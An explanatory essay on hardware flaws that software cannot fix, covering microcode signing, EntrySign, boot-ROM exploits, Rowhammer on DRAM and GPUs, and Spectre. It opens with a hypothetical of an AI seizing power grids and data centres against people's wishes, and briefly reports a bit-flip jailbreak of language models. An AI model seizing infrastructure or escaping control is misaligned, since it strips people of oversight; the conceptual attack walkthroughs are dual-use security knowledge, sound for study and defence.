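# Hardware flaws and physical access as attack routes that software defence cannot close

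## What a software update can and cannot change in a machine

A hardware vulnerability is a weakness in the physical parts of a computer, or in code permanently fixed into those parts at the factory. Most computer security concerns software, where a maker who learns of a flaw can correct the code and send customers the new version over the internet. Hardware flaws often cannot be fixed this way. The fault may lie in how tightly the manufacturer packed the memory cells, in a shortcut the processor takes, in start-up code that nobody can rewrite, or in wiring that anyone who opens the case can reach. Many hardware attacks also require physical access, meaning that someone must be able to touch the machine.

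Suppose an AI system took control of infrastructure such as power grids and data centres, against the wishes of the people who depend on them, and kept its software free of any bug that humans could find and exploit. Could people still get in through flaws in the hardware?

Clean software is less far-fetched than it was a few years ago. In spring 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, over its code. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 such fixes two versions before. Mozilla's engineers had found no kind of bug that a human expert could find and the new model could not, and they concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now hope to find them all. The security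 writer Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed, provided that makers write the patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla also set the condition that people must still be able to understand the code, which may stop being true as AI writes more of it.

A software update can fix a browser bug because the bug is a mistake in the source code. Even software with a mathematical proof, however, depends on conditions that the proof does not cover. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart from one another, and its developers have proved that the code does what its specification requires. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof holds only if the hardware works correctly within its operating conditions and nobody has tampered with it. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through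 timing, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are also unproved. The developers think that more proof work could close several of these gaps, including the start-up code, but they expect some assumptions about the physical world to remain whatever anyone proves. Flawless software written by an AI would still depend on such assumptions.

### The layers, and who can change them

A computer is a stack of layers, each relying on the ones beneath it. The lower a layer is, the fewer people can change it and the longer a change takes, except at the very bottom.

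Applications, such as browsers, databases and the control programs of a power station, are the top layer of a machine's software. Their developers can change them, and a fix can reach users within days if they install it. The operating system, which divides the machine's resources among the applications, is almost as easy to change, but an update usually needs a restart, and the maker has to adapt each fix for the older versions that customers still run.

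Firmware is software, stored on a device, that starts and runs the device's hardware. The best-known example is the BIOS, which a computer runs before the operating system loads. NIST, the US standards institute, observed in 2018 that makers often install firmware permanently and that owners may update it rarely or never during a device's life. Where an update is possible, the chip maker writes the fix, the company that built the computer adds it to the BIOS for each model, and an administrator installs it and restarts the machine.

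A processor contains microcode, instructions that define how some of its operations behave. Updating the microcode lets a maker correct certain hardware bugs after sale. Intel's original Pentium did not allow such updates, and when customers learned in 1994 that it got some divisions wrong, Intel ended up replacing chips. *Microcode updates*, from the open-source firmware project coreboot, notes that a microcode update could have fixed that bug, and that software has been able to update Intel's microcode since the next design, the Pentium Pro.

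A reset generally clears a microcode update, according to Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance*. The processor then starts with the factory microcode from its internal read-only memory, so the machine has to load the update again at every start, preferably before the BIOS runs its first instruction. If the BIOS holds an old version, the operating system can load a newer one a little later. *The Linux Microcode Loader*, by Yu, Petkov and Raj, gives updating machines that their makers no longer support as one use of this second route. Linux can also load microcode while a machine is doing its normal work, but that can cause unpredictable behaviour, and the developers have switched it off by default.

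Only the processor's maker can write microcode that the processor will accept, because the chip checks a digital signature on each update. A data centre operator who discovered a processor flaw could not write the microcode to fix it. Software companies are hardly better placed. Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux, states in *CVE-2024-56161* that it has little or no visibility into microcode files and in most cases only passes them on. An AI in charge of the data centre could not write the fix either, however well it could program, unless it also controlled the maker's signing key or found a way around the signature check.

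EntrySign, a flaw in the signature check on AMD's microcode, gives an idea of how quickly such flaws can be fixed. Google researchers found that AMD's processors would accept forged microcode. Tom's Hardware's *You can now jailbreak your AMD CPU* traces the mistake to how AMD computed the fingerprint that its signature covers. The company used an unsuitable function, with a key that NIST had published as an example. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD had a fix on 17 December, and the two companies went public on 3 February 2025. That is quick for this layer, but AMD's bulletin (2025) still listed one line of embedded chips as awaiting a fix in May 2025, and AMD had added the Zen 5 generation to the affected products that April.

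Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a notice from another Linux distributor, explains that an operating-system update cannot fully cure the flaw, because the check happens earlier in start-up, and that owners need a new BIOS from their machine's manufacturer. In April 2026, fourteen months after the disclosure, Ubuntu had the supporting changes in its newest release and was still working on the older ones. A machine with an old BIOS also misses later fixes, since it cannot verify microcode in the new signature format. Since October 2025, AMD has had such machines fall back on the last compatible version until someone updates the BIOS.

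Updates cannot change most of what lies below microcode. The boot ROM, the first code that a chip runs, is built into the silicon at the factory. Fuses are tiny one-time switches that a manufacturer blows to record such things as a key or a disabled test port, and nobody can restore a blown one. Designers can let a chip load small corrections to its ROM at the next start, but code already on the chip must check them first. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a standard catalogue of weaknesses in software and hardware, recommends allowing for such corrections, but warns that some of the code that starts the hardware and checks their signatures will always be "not patchable".

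The circuits themselves, the transistors and memory cells, change only when the manufacturer designs a new chip. A new design typically takes years and does not fix the chips already sold.

Finally, no update from the maker can alter the exposed wiring, meaning the tracks between the chips, the connectors and the test points on the circuit board. A person with a screwdriver and some skill can alter it without a signing key or password.

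### Removed, mitigated or there until replacement

Once someone finds a flaw, a software update can sometimes remove it completely. Firefox 150, for example, fixes 271 vulnerabilities for anyone who installs it.

Updates make some hardware flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Engineers call such a measure a mitigation, and it tends to have drawbacks. The usual example is Spectre, a family of flaws in which a processor's guesses about upcoming work leak secrets. Manufacturers made it harder to exploit by changing software and microcode, but some of these changes slow the machine down.

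The remaining flaws last as long as the part does. MITRE's *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust* describes one in the boot ROM of the Nvidia Tegra X1, the chip in Nintendo's Switch games console, which Nintendo could fix only in new consoles. ITPro's *Intel ‘unable to fix’ critical hardware-encoded CPU flaw* reported another, made public in 2020, in the boot ROM of the security controller inside most Intel chipsets then on sale. Intel advised affected customers to replace the hardware. But replacement may cost too much or disrupt operations too badly, according to MITRE's entry on components that cannot be updated, and the flawed part then stays in service, sometimes for many years.

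The new BIOS removes the EntrySign flaw for practical purposes, but the factory microcode on the chip presumably still contains the old check, so the fix has to load successfully every time the machine starts.

### Where the attacker stands

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate flaws, classifies attackers by how close they have to get to the target. *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, defines the four categories. A network attacker can be anywhere on the internet. An adjacent attacker has to share something with the target, such as a Wi-Fi network. A local attacker works through the ability to read, write or run things on the machine. A physical attacker has to touch it, briefly or persistently. For hardware flaws, it makes sense to count adjacent attackers as a kind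 of network attacker and to split physical attackers into those with minutes of access and those with hours, because the two groups can do such different things.

That leaves four positions for an attacker. In the first, the attacker can only send data or code over a network and hope that a program on the other side mishandles it. In the second, the attacker's code already runs on the machine, perhaps as an ordinary customer's program on a shared server or with an administrator's rights. This includes a script in a web page, even though its author may be far away.

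The third position is brief physical access. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on the boot ROM of Apple's A12 and A13 chips, which are used in millions of phones according to SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*. The attacker must connect the phone to a small device, and the attack then finishes in under two seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026). The fourth is prolonged physical access, where the attacker has hours alone with the machine or has it on a laboratory bench, with time to open it, attach equipment to the wiring and try again after each failure. Someone who handles a machine before delivery can have the same opportunity.

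Attackers can exploit some hardware flaws without physical access to the machine. Rowhammer is a defect in memory chips that an ordinary program can trigger by using some memory cells heavily enough to corrupt their neighbours. EntrySign requires administrator rights on the machine but not physical access.

An attacker with physical access does not always need a flaw. They can cut the power, use a console that someone left logged in, or carry off an unencrypted disk. The scoring system's example of a physical attack, which Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0* reproduces, is the cold boot attack, in which an attacker who has reached the machine gets its disk encryption keys. It works because memory chips normally keep their contents for a short while after the power is cut.

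The scoring system always puts physical attacks in the lowest of three levels on this part of the scale, because far fewer people can reach a machine in person than over a network. That is sensible against criminals on the internet, but it is a poor guide when the opponent already controls the machine's software and the people trying to get in are standing next to it. EntrySign would do little for those people, since it requires administrator's rights, which someone locked out of the system does not have.

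### Secure start-up, protected memory and attestation

Software cannot guarantee that the hardware it runs on is trustworthy, so manufacturers have built checks into the hardware. Many of the best-known hardware attacks target one of these checks.

Secure start-up makes sure that a machine runs only software its maker has approved. The maker digitally signs each piece of software with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the software unaltered. On a phone, as Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes, the processor first runs the boot ROM, which contains Apple's public key. The boot ROM uses the key to check the bootloader, the program that loads the next stage, and each stage checks the next until the operating system is running. Servers follow the same pattern, as Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data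 Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* explains, with the hardware first checking the BIOS and the later components following in order. Since a check can fail, NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) also asks makers to provide ways to detect unauthorised changes to firmware and recover from them.

Engineers call the boot ROM the root of trust because every later security check depends on it being correct, and nothing checks the boot ROM itself. Attackers who get their own code running there can skip the later checks, which is why the usbliter8 exploit matters even though it requires physical access to the phone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* notes that an operating-system update cannot fully correct this kind of flaw.

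Secure start-up controls which software runs, but it does not hide the data that software handles, which someone with the right equipment could read from the memory chips or the wires that carry it. With memory encryption, the processor scrambles data before sending it to memory and unscrambles it on return, using a key that stays inside the processor, so a person tapping the wires sees only gibberish. Apple applies a similar idea to stored files. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, passes the keys to the encryption circuit through a special channel, without exposing them to the main processor or the operating system.

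A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor whose contents are meant to stay secret even from the machine's own operating system. The main reason to want one is cloud computing, where a customer who rents a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others) would otherwise have to trust the cloud company and all its administrators. AMD's version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software does not hold.

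The customer still needs to know that the host isn't faking the protection. Attestation is meant to show this through a signed statement from the chip about what it is and what software it runs. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, adds facts such as its firmware version, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The customer checks the statement remotely before sending any data. Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI requests. According to a passage of Apple's security guide reproduced by ConductAtlas, the Secure Enclave in each server verifies the software at start-up and attests to the server's software and configuration.

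EntrySign was serious because both the TEE and the attestation depend on the layers beneath them. SEV is meant to keep out the cloud company's own administrators, but Red Hat warns that an administrator with forged microcode could read or alter the virtual machines SEV protects. The fix includes a separate update to keep attestation trustworthy, which works only on machines that already have the new firmware. A customer who reads the attestation report can refuse a machine that lacks the fix but cannot apply it.

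## How Rowhammer flips bits in memory

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Each DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, and a transistor connects the capacitor to the rest of the chip when the processor needs the bit. The charge leaks away, so the machine has to restore it at regular intervals, a process called refresh. In the memory that ordinary processors use, every cell is refreshed at least once every 32 to 64 milliseconds.

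The cells sit in rows, and the rows are grouped into blocks called banks. The graphics card examined in *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) has rows of one or two kilobytes and tens of thousands of rows in each bank. To read any cell, a chip has to open the whole row and copy its contents into a buffer, and it must close that row before it can open another in the same bank. Opening a row, called activating it, also slightly disturbs the rows beside it, so their cells lose charge a little faster.

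Normally the next refresh comes long before a cell loses enough charge to matter. But if a program makes the chip open the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that the chip reads the wrong value. The next refresh then makes the error permanent, because refreshing a cell means reading its value and writing it back.

Yoongu Kim and colleagues published the first detailed study of Rowhammer in 2014, under the title *Flipping bits in memory without accessing them*. The processor and the operating system check that each program uses only its own memory. A program that hammers a row passes every check because it only reads memory it owns, but it can flip bits in neighbouring memory that it never accesses, which may belong to another program or to the operating system. The proof of the seL4 microkernel does not cover this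 because it assumes that the hardware works correctly.

The problem has grown as memory chips have become denser. According to figures collected by Lin and colleagues, about 139,000 activations could flip a bit in DDR3, the memory generation Kim's group tested. In later tests, only 10,000 were enough in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, the low-power memory used in phones.

### From one flipped bit to control of the machine

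Most random flips would crash a program or do nothing noticeable. To gain control, an attacker needs a flip in the right place, usually in a page table.

Each program has its own private set of memory addresses, and the operating system keeps page tables that translate them into real locations. Memory is divided into blocks called pages, and each entry in a page table holds the number of one real page, along with some bits that record what the program may do with it. A program cannot edit its own page table. If it could, it would be able to enter the number of any page and read or change everything on the machine.

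Suppose an entry points to page 40, which is 101000 in binary. If the second digit from the left flips from 0 to 1, the number becomes 111000, which is 56. The processor then sends the program to page 56 instead of page 40, with no warning, because it does not check whether the page number in the table is correct.

The attacker's program first hammers its own memory to learn which cells flip. It then gives up the memory around a weak cell and arranges its requests so that the operating system is likely to put a page table there. It hammers again to flip a bit in a page table entry, which then points to a different page. Because the program has already filled memory with page tables, that page is probably also a page table, and the program can write to it. From then on it can edit its own address translations and reach any memory in the machine, including the operating system's record of which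 user the program belongs to. Changing that record gives the program an administrator's rights. In 2015, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, published a way to gain the operating system's own privileges through Rowhammer.

Rowhammer needs code running on the machine, but the attacker can be far away. The code can have very few privileges, and *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites several attacks that work from a script in a web page. In 2018, Andrei Tatar and colleagues carried out the attack over a network, using a feature of some data centres that lets one machine read and write another's memory directly. Standing next to a machine does not help someone who is locked out of it use Rowhammer unless they can also get a program to run there.

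### Defences in the memory chips

Memory makers built a defence called target row refresh (TRR) into their chips from DDR4 onwards. The chip tracks rows that open unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh before the damage builds up. Makers do not publish how their versions work, so researchers have had to infer the details from experiments.

The chip can keep track of only a limited number of rows. In 2020 Pietro Frigo and colleagues published TRRespass, an attack in which a program opens so many other rows that the chip loses track of the ones next to the target. Two years later Patrick Jattke and colleagues published Blacksmith, which spends more of the available time opening the rows next to the target and less opening decoys. It produced up to 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte of DDR4.

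Error-correcting code (ECC) is an older protection that engineers designed for accidental errors. The memory stores a few extra check bits with each piece of data, and the most common kind of ECC can repair one flipped bit and detect two. It uses only bit patterns that differ from one another in at least four places. After one flip, the data differs from the correct pattern in one bit and from any other valid pattern in at least three, so the hardware can safely restore it. After two flips, the data may be equally close to several valid patterns, so the hardware can only report an error. After three flips, the data may be one bit away from a wrong but valid pattern, in which case the hardware flips a fourth bit and passes on false data as if it were correct.

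An attacker who can produce three bit flips close together can therefore get past ECC. Lucian Cojocar and colleagues did so on DDR3 memory in 2019, and Nureddin Kamadan and colleagues on DDR4 servers in 2025.

DDR5, the current generation, has some error correction inside each chip and newer forms of TRR. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich reported the first bit flips on a DDR5 module, using an attack called ZenHammer. AMD, whose processors they had used, called the problem an industry-wide memory issue and said it was still assessing the DDR5 result.

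The evidence became much stronger in 2025 with Phoenix, an attack from ETH Zurich and Google. According to Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, Phoenix flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 modules tested and gained higher privileges on an ordinary PC with default settings in 109 seconds. All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, and the team ran its experiments on one AMD desktop processor. Phoenix therefore shows that a recent module with its standard defences can fail quickly, but it provides little evidence about memory from other makers. Antipov also notes that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack in a real incident.

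### Graphics cards

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the computing for AI, and many use a kind of DRAM called GDDR. Until 2025 nobody had publicly shown Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card. The attack is harder there than on a normal processor, partly because Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, does not disclose how addresses correspond to rows. Reading memory also takes about four times as long, and the memory is refreshed more often, so a simple program cannot open a row often enough to flip bits.

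Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto worked out the memory's layout from small differences in how long reads took, and made up for the slow memory by running many threads at once. With ECC switched off, their attack, GPUHammer, caused eight bit flips across the four banks they tested on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card also available from cloud companies. After they told Nvidia, the company advised customers to switch ECC on. SecurityWeek reported the researchers' warning that this can reduce speed and memory capacity. On these cards, the check bits take up 6.25% of the memory, and the slowdown can reach 10%.

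In April 2026 three groups went further, with attacks called GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. A GPU has its own page tables, and each entry can point either to the GPU's own memory or to the computer's main memory. All three attacks corrupt an entry in these tables, which gives the attacker's program control of the GPU's memory. The program then tries to reach main memory from there.

Whether GDDRHammer and GeForge can take over a whole machine depends partly on software. Many computers have an IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can read or change, and the attacks take over the machine only if it is off. According to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings. An owner can turn it on without buying anything.

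GPUBreach, also developed at Toronto, works even when the IOMMU is on. It uses previously unknown bugs in Nvidia's driver, the software through which the operating system controls the card, according to *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026). The researchers told Nvidia on 11 November 2025, and Google paid them a reward, according to CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption*. Nvidia can fix driver bugs with a software patch.

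An update or a changed setting can block each of the known routes from the GPU to the rest of the computer, but neither stops the bit flips. An attacker who controls the page tables on the card can still read or change anything else in its memory. On a GPU that several customers share, that could include another customer's data or AI model.

These attacks also produced few flips, so ECC still seemed sufficient until the next attack, GPUThor. The table gives the flips per gigabyte that Lin and colleagues list for each attack on the same type of card with ECC off.

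| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Route to the rest of the computer |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | None shown; corrupts data on the card |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Needs the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Works with the IOMMU on, through driver bugs |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Needs the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Uses GPUBreach's method, so works with the IOMMU on |

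### What GPUThor did, and how practical it is

GPUThor applies the idea behind Blacksmith to graphics cards, where earlier attacks had opened the important rows about as often as the decoys. A GPU often merges repeated requests for the same row into one, which saves time in normal use but weakens the attack. Lin and colleagues found a way to stop the merging. They also found that the card's TRR acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed, which left more time for hammering.

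They tried the result on four workstation cards of Nvidia's Ampere generation, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, hammering four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank. Extrapolating from those banks gives between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. The highest rate, on the A5000, is about two thirds of Blacksmith's worst case on DDR4.

The paper's claim of up to 23,500 times more flips than earlier work compares its result on the A5000 with GPUHammer's published result on the A6000, a different and apparently less vulnerable card. When the researchers ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor produced between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips as GPUHammer. With ECC off, the whole attack, from first searching for weak cells to gaining control of the computer, took about a minute on each card, compared with almost 22 hours on the A6000 using GPUHammer's technique.

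Flips can defeat ECC only when they land close together, which is more likely when there are many of them. On these cards, each byte of check data protects 16 bytes. Among roughly 189,000 flips on the four cards, the researchers found 387 cases of two flips in the same 16 bytes, which ECC could detect but not repair. They also found two cases of three flips in the same 16 bytes, both on the A5000, which ECC could miss.

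All those counts come from cards with ECC off. The A4000, A4500 and A5000 were in cloud machines whose provider gave customers no way to turn it on, so the researchers could test ECC only on their own A6000. On that card, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it repaired incorrectly.

A detected error stops every program on the card until it is reset, so causing these errors is enough to let an attacker repeatedly put a GPU out of action. The researchers caused about one such error per hour and estimated that a cloud machine under constant attack would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. After nine errors in one bank, the card also sets a flag marking it as due for replacement, which happened to their A6000 within 18 hours.

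They also gained administrator's rights on the computer with ECC on. The attack using the one silent error worked even with the IOMMU on, using the method from GPUBreach, so fixing the driver bugs should presumably stop it from spreading beyond the card. The detected errors could also be exploited, because the card takes about ten milliseconds to stop running programs after it finds one, and a program can use the corrupted page table in that time. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in usable positions. Attacks using detected errors need the IOMMU off, since the GPUBreach method takes too long.

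Press accounts disagree about how serious the attack is. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the attack takes control on all four cards with ECC enabled, but only one card had ECC on in the experiments. CyberInsider reports a reset about every two hours, whereas the paper reports one detected error per hour. In *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) calls the attack "partially effective" and attacks of this type "largely theoretical".

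With ECC on, the paper's attack needed about four days of searching before a final stage of under two minutes. The researchers also assumed that their program had the machine to itself, with no other customers' programs moving data around in memory. A patient attacker with an ordinary account could meet those conditions. The provider supplied the cards with ECC off, and attacking them in that state does not require the same patience.

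The researchers also saw no flips on several newer GDDR6 cards, one card with GDDR6X, and one with HBM2, an early version of the stacked memory found in many data-centre GPUs. The A10 showed no flips either, although it uses the same processor design as the A6000, so the difference probably lies in the memory or its built-in defence. But the researchers tested only one gigabyte on each of these cards, with methods they had developed on the older ones. Earlier laboratory tests caused flips in HBM2 chips outside a GPU after around 20,000 activations, so HBM2 is not immune in principle.

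### Flipped bits in AI models

An attacker can do damage with a flipped bit without taking over the computer. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, consists largely of stored numbers called weights, which it multiplies by its inputs. Changing one weight can ruin the result.

Many models store weights as 16-bit numbers. In the common format known as FP16, one bit gives the sign, five give an exponent and ten give the fraction. For ordinary values the number is

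$$(-1)^{s} \times 2^{E-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

where *s* is the sign bit, *E* is the exponent as a whole number from 1 to 30, and *f* is the fraction. The top exponent bit is worth 16. If it flips from 0 to 1, *E* rises by 16 and the value grows by a factor of 2^16, or 65,536.

A weight of 0.01 is about 1.28 × 2^−7, so its exponent *E* is 8, or 01000 in binary. Flipping the top bit changes the exponent to 11000, or 24, and the weight becomes 1.28 × 2^9, about 655. If the other weights in that part of the network are still small fractions, this one swamps them and the output no longer depends much on the real input. Any weight with a magnitude below 1 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so nearly every weight in a typical model has a bit that can cause this kind of jump if it flips.

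Lin and colleagues used GPUHammer to make such flips in five well-known image-recognition models, including AlexNet and ResNet50. A single flip lowered accuracy by 56% to 80%. In the worst case, they report on the project's website, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%. That is the accuracy expected from random guessing among a thousand labels, the usual number in such tests.

The attacker had to share the GPU with the model and place one of the model's weights in a vulnerable memory location, and ECC had to be off. Random flips would mostly do less harm, because only one bit in sixteen is the top exponent bit, and flipping the lowest fraction bit changes a weight by less than a tenth of a percent.

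The experiment did not include a large language model. The arithmetic is the same for any model that uses FP16, so one bad flip could in principle spoil a language model too. But the damage would depend on the network's design and where the weight sits in it, so it can't be predicted from results on image models. Weights stored as 8-bit integers have no exponent bits, so a flip cannot push them beyond the format's normal range. Many of the largest models also run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, where GPUThor has not yet caused any flips.

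Zachary Coalson and colleagues reported in *PrisonBreak* (2025) that flipping at most 25 chosen bits could jailbreak a language model, making it do things its developers had trained it to refuse. An attacker would need to know the model's weights to choose the bits, and would then have to flip all of them. Wrecking a model's output is much easier than changing its behaviour in a way the attacker wants.

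### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to refresh memory more often, which leaves less time for hammering between refreshes. This slows the memory, because a bank cannot serve requests while it is being refreshed. The Phoenix paper reports a slowdown of 8.4% when the refresh rate is tripled. Any new generation of memory whose bits flip after fewer activations would need even more frequent refreshes.

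AMD chose a different change in October 2026. New BIOS versions for some of its desktop boards switch DDR5 to Mixed Refresh Mode, which adds other kinds of refresh to the normal one. According to Antipov, AMD confirmed in a security bulletin that it had released the update to protect against Rowhammer. His article is headlined as a DDR5 slowdown, but neither he nor the German magazine that described the change gives a measurement. The Phoenix figure of 8.4% does not apply because the mechanism is different. The clearest problem so far is that memory tuned to run faster than standard may become unstable. Owners can switch back to the old mode, but they lose the extra protection. Like any BIOS update, the new mode reaches a computer only through its board maker.

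An operating system can also help by keeping different users' memory in non-adjacent rows, so that a program can damage only its own data, or by slowing down programs that open rows suspiciously often. Researchers have proposed several such schemes for normal processors, and Lin and colleagues think they could work on GPUs if the driver supported them. An administrator can also watch the count of errors that ECC has repaired, since a sudden rise may reveal an attack, but on the cards they tested, that counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Memory encryption, a defence against people who tap the wires, hides data but does not stop cells from losing charge.

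Stronger ECC would make flips harder to exploit. Chipkill, an existing kind, can repair data even if a whole memory chip fails. It needs more check data and memory traffic, though, and the weaker kind already adds noticeable overhead on GPUs. Some newer Nvidia GPUs limit the effects of a detected error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder to disable the whole card. However, they still use the kind of ECC that three flips can defeat.

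Better tracking of activations comes closest to addressing the cause. JEDEC, which sets memory standards, has adopted two designs. With refresh management, the memory controller gives the chip extra time for protective refreshes when a bank has had many activations. With per-row activation counting, every row has its own counter, so an attacker cannot use decoys to crowd other rows out of the record. The chip gets time to refresh a row's neighbours when its count nears the danger level. The designers still have to set the limit low enough for the weakest cell, and nobody knows yet how much the counting would slow down a GPU.

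In 2025 the GPUHammer researchers knew of no commercial system that used either design, though some graphics cards with GDDR6X now appear to have refresh management. Counters have to be part of the memory chip, so a software update cannot add them to modules already in service, which will stay vulnerable until they are replaced.

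## How Spectre reads secrets through a processor's guesses

Spectre lets a program read memory it has no right to access. Unlike Rowhammer, which lets a program change such memory, Spectre doesn't depend on a component failing. It exploits a shortcut deliberately built into nearly every fast processor.

A processor works much faster than main memory. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), the paper that named the flaw, puts the wait for a value from memory at up to several hundred clock cycles. Often the program needs that value to decide what to do next, at a decision point called a branch. Instead of waiting, the processor guesses which way the program will go, based on a record of what happened at recent branches. It saves a checkpoint of its working state and continues along the guessed path. This saves time if the guess was right. Otherwise, the processor returns to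 the checkpoint and discards the work, which engineers call transient execution.

When the processor returns to the checkpoint, it restores the program's own data but not the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Designers saw no need to restore the cache because its contents affect only how long a program takes, not its results. But a program can time a read to tell whether the data was already in the cache. Timing is a side channel, a by-product of computation that leaks information. Attackers had used side channels against encryption programs since the 1990s, but until Spectre they could only observe work that the victim's program was supposed to do.

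### A bounds check, step by step

Suppose a program keeps a list of 16 numbers and lets other programs ask for any item on it. Before each read, it checks that the requested position is within the list. This bounds check stops anyone from reading the memory beyond the list. One byte of a password, with the value 83, is stored in that memory at what would be position 1,000. After reading a number from the list, the program looks up the entry with that number in a second table, which the attacker can also read.

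1. The attacker asks for valid positions several times. The check passes each time, so the processor's record now predicts that it will pass again.
2. The attacker pushes the length of the list out of the cache, so that the processor will have to fetch it from main memory.
3. The attacker asks for position 1,000. The processor cannot finish the check until the length arrives, so it guesses that the request is valid. It reads the byte at position 1,000, which is 83, and looks up entry 83 in the table. This brings entry 83 into the cache.
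4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards its work, and the program refuses the request, just as its author intended.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the table's 256 entries, one for every value a byte can have. Entry 83 arrives faster than the others, so the secret byte is 83.

Repeating this for other positions reveals the rest of the password. A programmer checking the program's logic would find no mistake, and a proof that the code meets its specification would still hold.

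Kocher and colleagues used this method to read the whole memory of a test program. They also wrote a script in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read data from the browser running it. The attack worked on Intel and AMD processors and on phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm.

Researchers call the bounds-check attack variant 1. Most recent work concerns variant 2, which uses jumps whose destination the program works out as it runs. The processor guesses these destinations from a table of recent jumps, which stores only part of each address to save space. An attacker's program can therefore make jumps that the processor confuses with the victim's. When the victim reaches its jump, the processor briefly runs a piece of the victim's code that the attacker chose because it leaves data in the cache. The kernel, the core of the operating system, is the most useful target because it can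 usually read all of the machine's memory.

Spectre can only read memory, because transient execution never changes a program's actual data. An attacker who wants control therefore has to steal something useful, such as a password or key, and then use it.

### Why Meltdown was easier to fix

Meltdown, published at the same time as Spectre in January 2018, also recovers data from traces in the cache, but it has a different cause. On many Intel processors, a program could try to read the kernel's memory directly, and the processor would pass the data on to the next instructions before acting on the failed permission check. The processor then stopped the program with an error, but the data had already left a trace in the cache.

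Operating-system developers blocked Meltdown by removing most of the kernel's memory from the page tables used while ordinary programs run. Intel later changed its processors to stop the leak. Neither change required giving up branch prediction, since Meltdown does not use it.

In a Spectre attack, the victim's code reads only memory that it is allowed to read, so no permission check fails and the software fix for Meltdown does not help. To remove Spectre entirely, processors would have to stop guessing, which would make them far slower, or guess without leaving any measurable trace, which nobody has managed in a fast commercial chip. By 2021 the processor makers did not plan to remove Spectre completely in hardware and recommended software mitigations.

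### The main defences and what they cost

A fence is an instruction that makes the processor finish earlier work before it goes on, so a fence at a bounds check stops the processor from reading ahead on a guess. *Spectre is here to stay* (McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google engineers who had been defending the Chrome browser, found that fences before every branch or every read slowed programs by orders of magnitude. Programmers therefore put fences only where they expect trouble, and they can miss places that need one.

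Masking slows the program less. The program uses arithmetic to turn any position beyond the end of the list into a harmless one, so that the processor reads nothing secret even when it guesses wrong. McIlroy and colleagues proved that a form of masking stops variant 1 in their model of a processor.

Retpolines protect against variant 2. The compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, replaces each vulnerable jump with an instruction that normally returns from a subroutine. The processor predicts returns separately from jumps, and the software has just set that prediction to a harmless location. The processor therefore no longer gains speed by guessing where these jumps lead.

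The system can also flush the branch predictor, erasing what it has recorded, when the machine switches between programs. The processor then guesses badly until it has built up a new record. Flushing at every entry to the kernel slows the machine considerably, but flushing only at particular moments can have very little effect on speed. In early measurements, Intel's first microcode countermeasures slowed the worst-affected task by 440%, so it took more than five times as long. Typical slowdowns are much smaller, and newer processors can keep the kernel's predictions apart from those of ordinary programs without a full flush.

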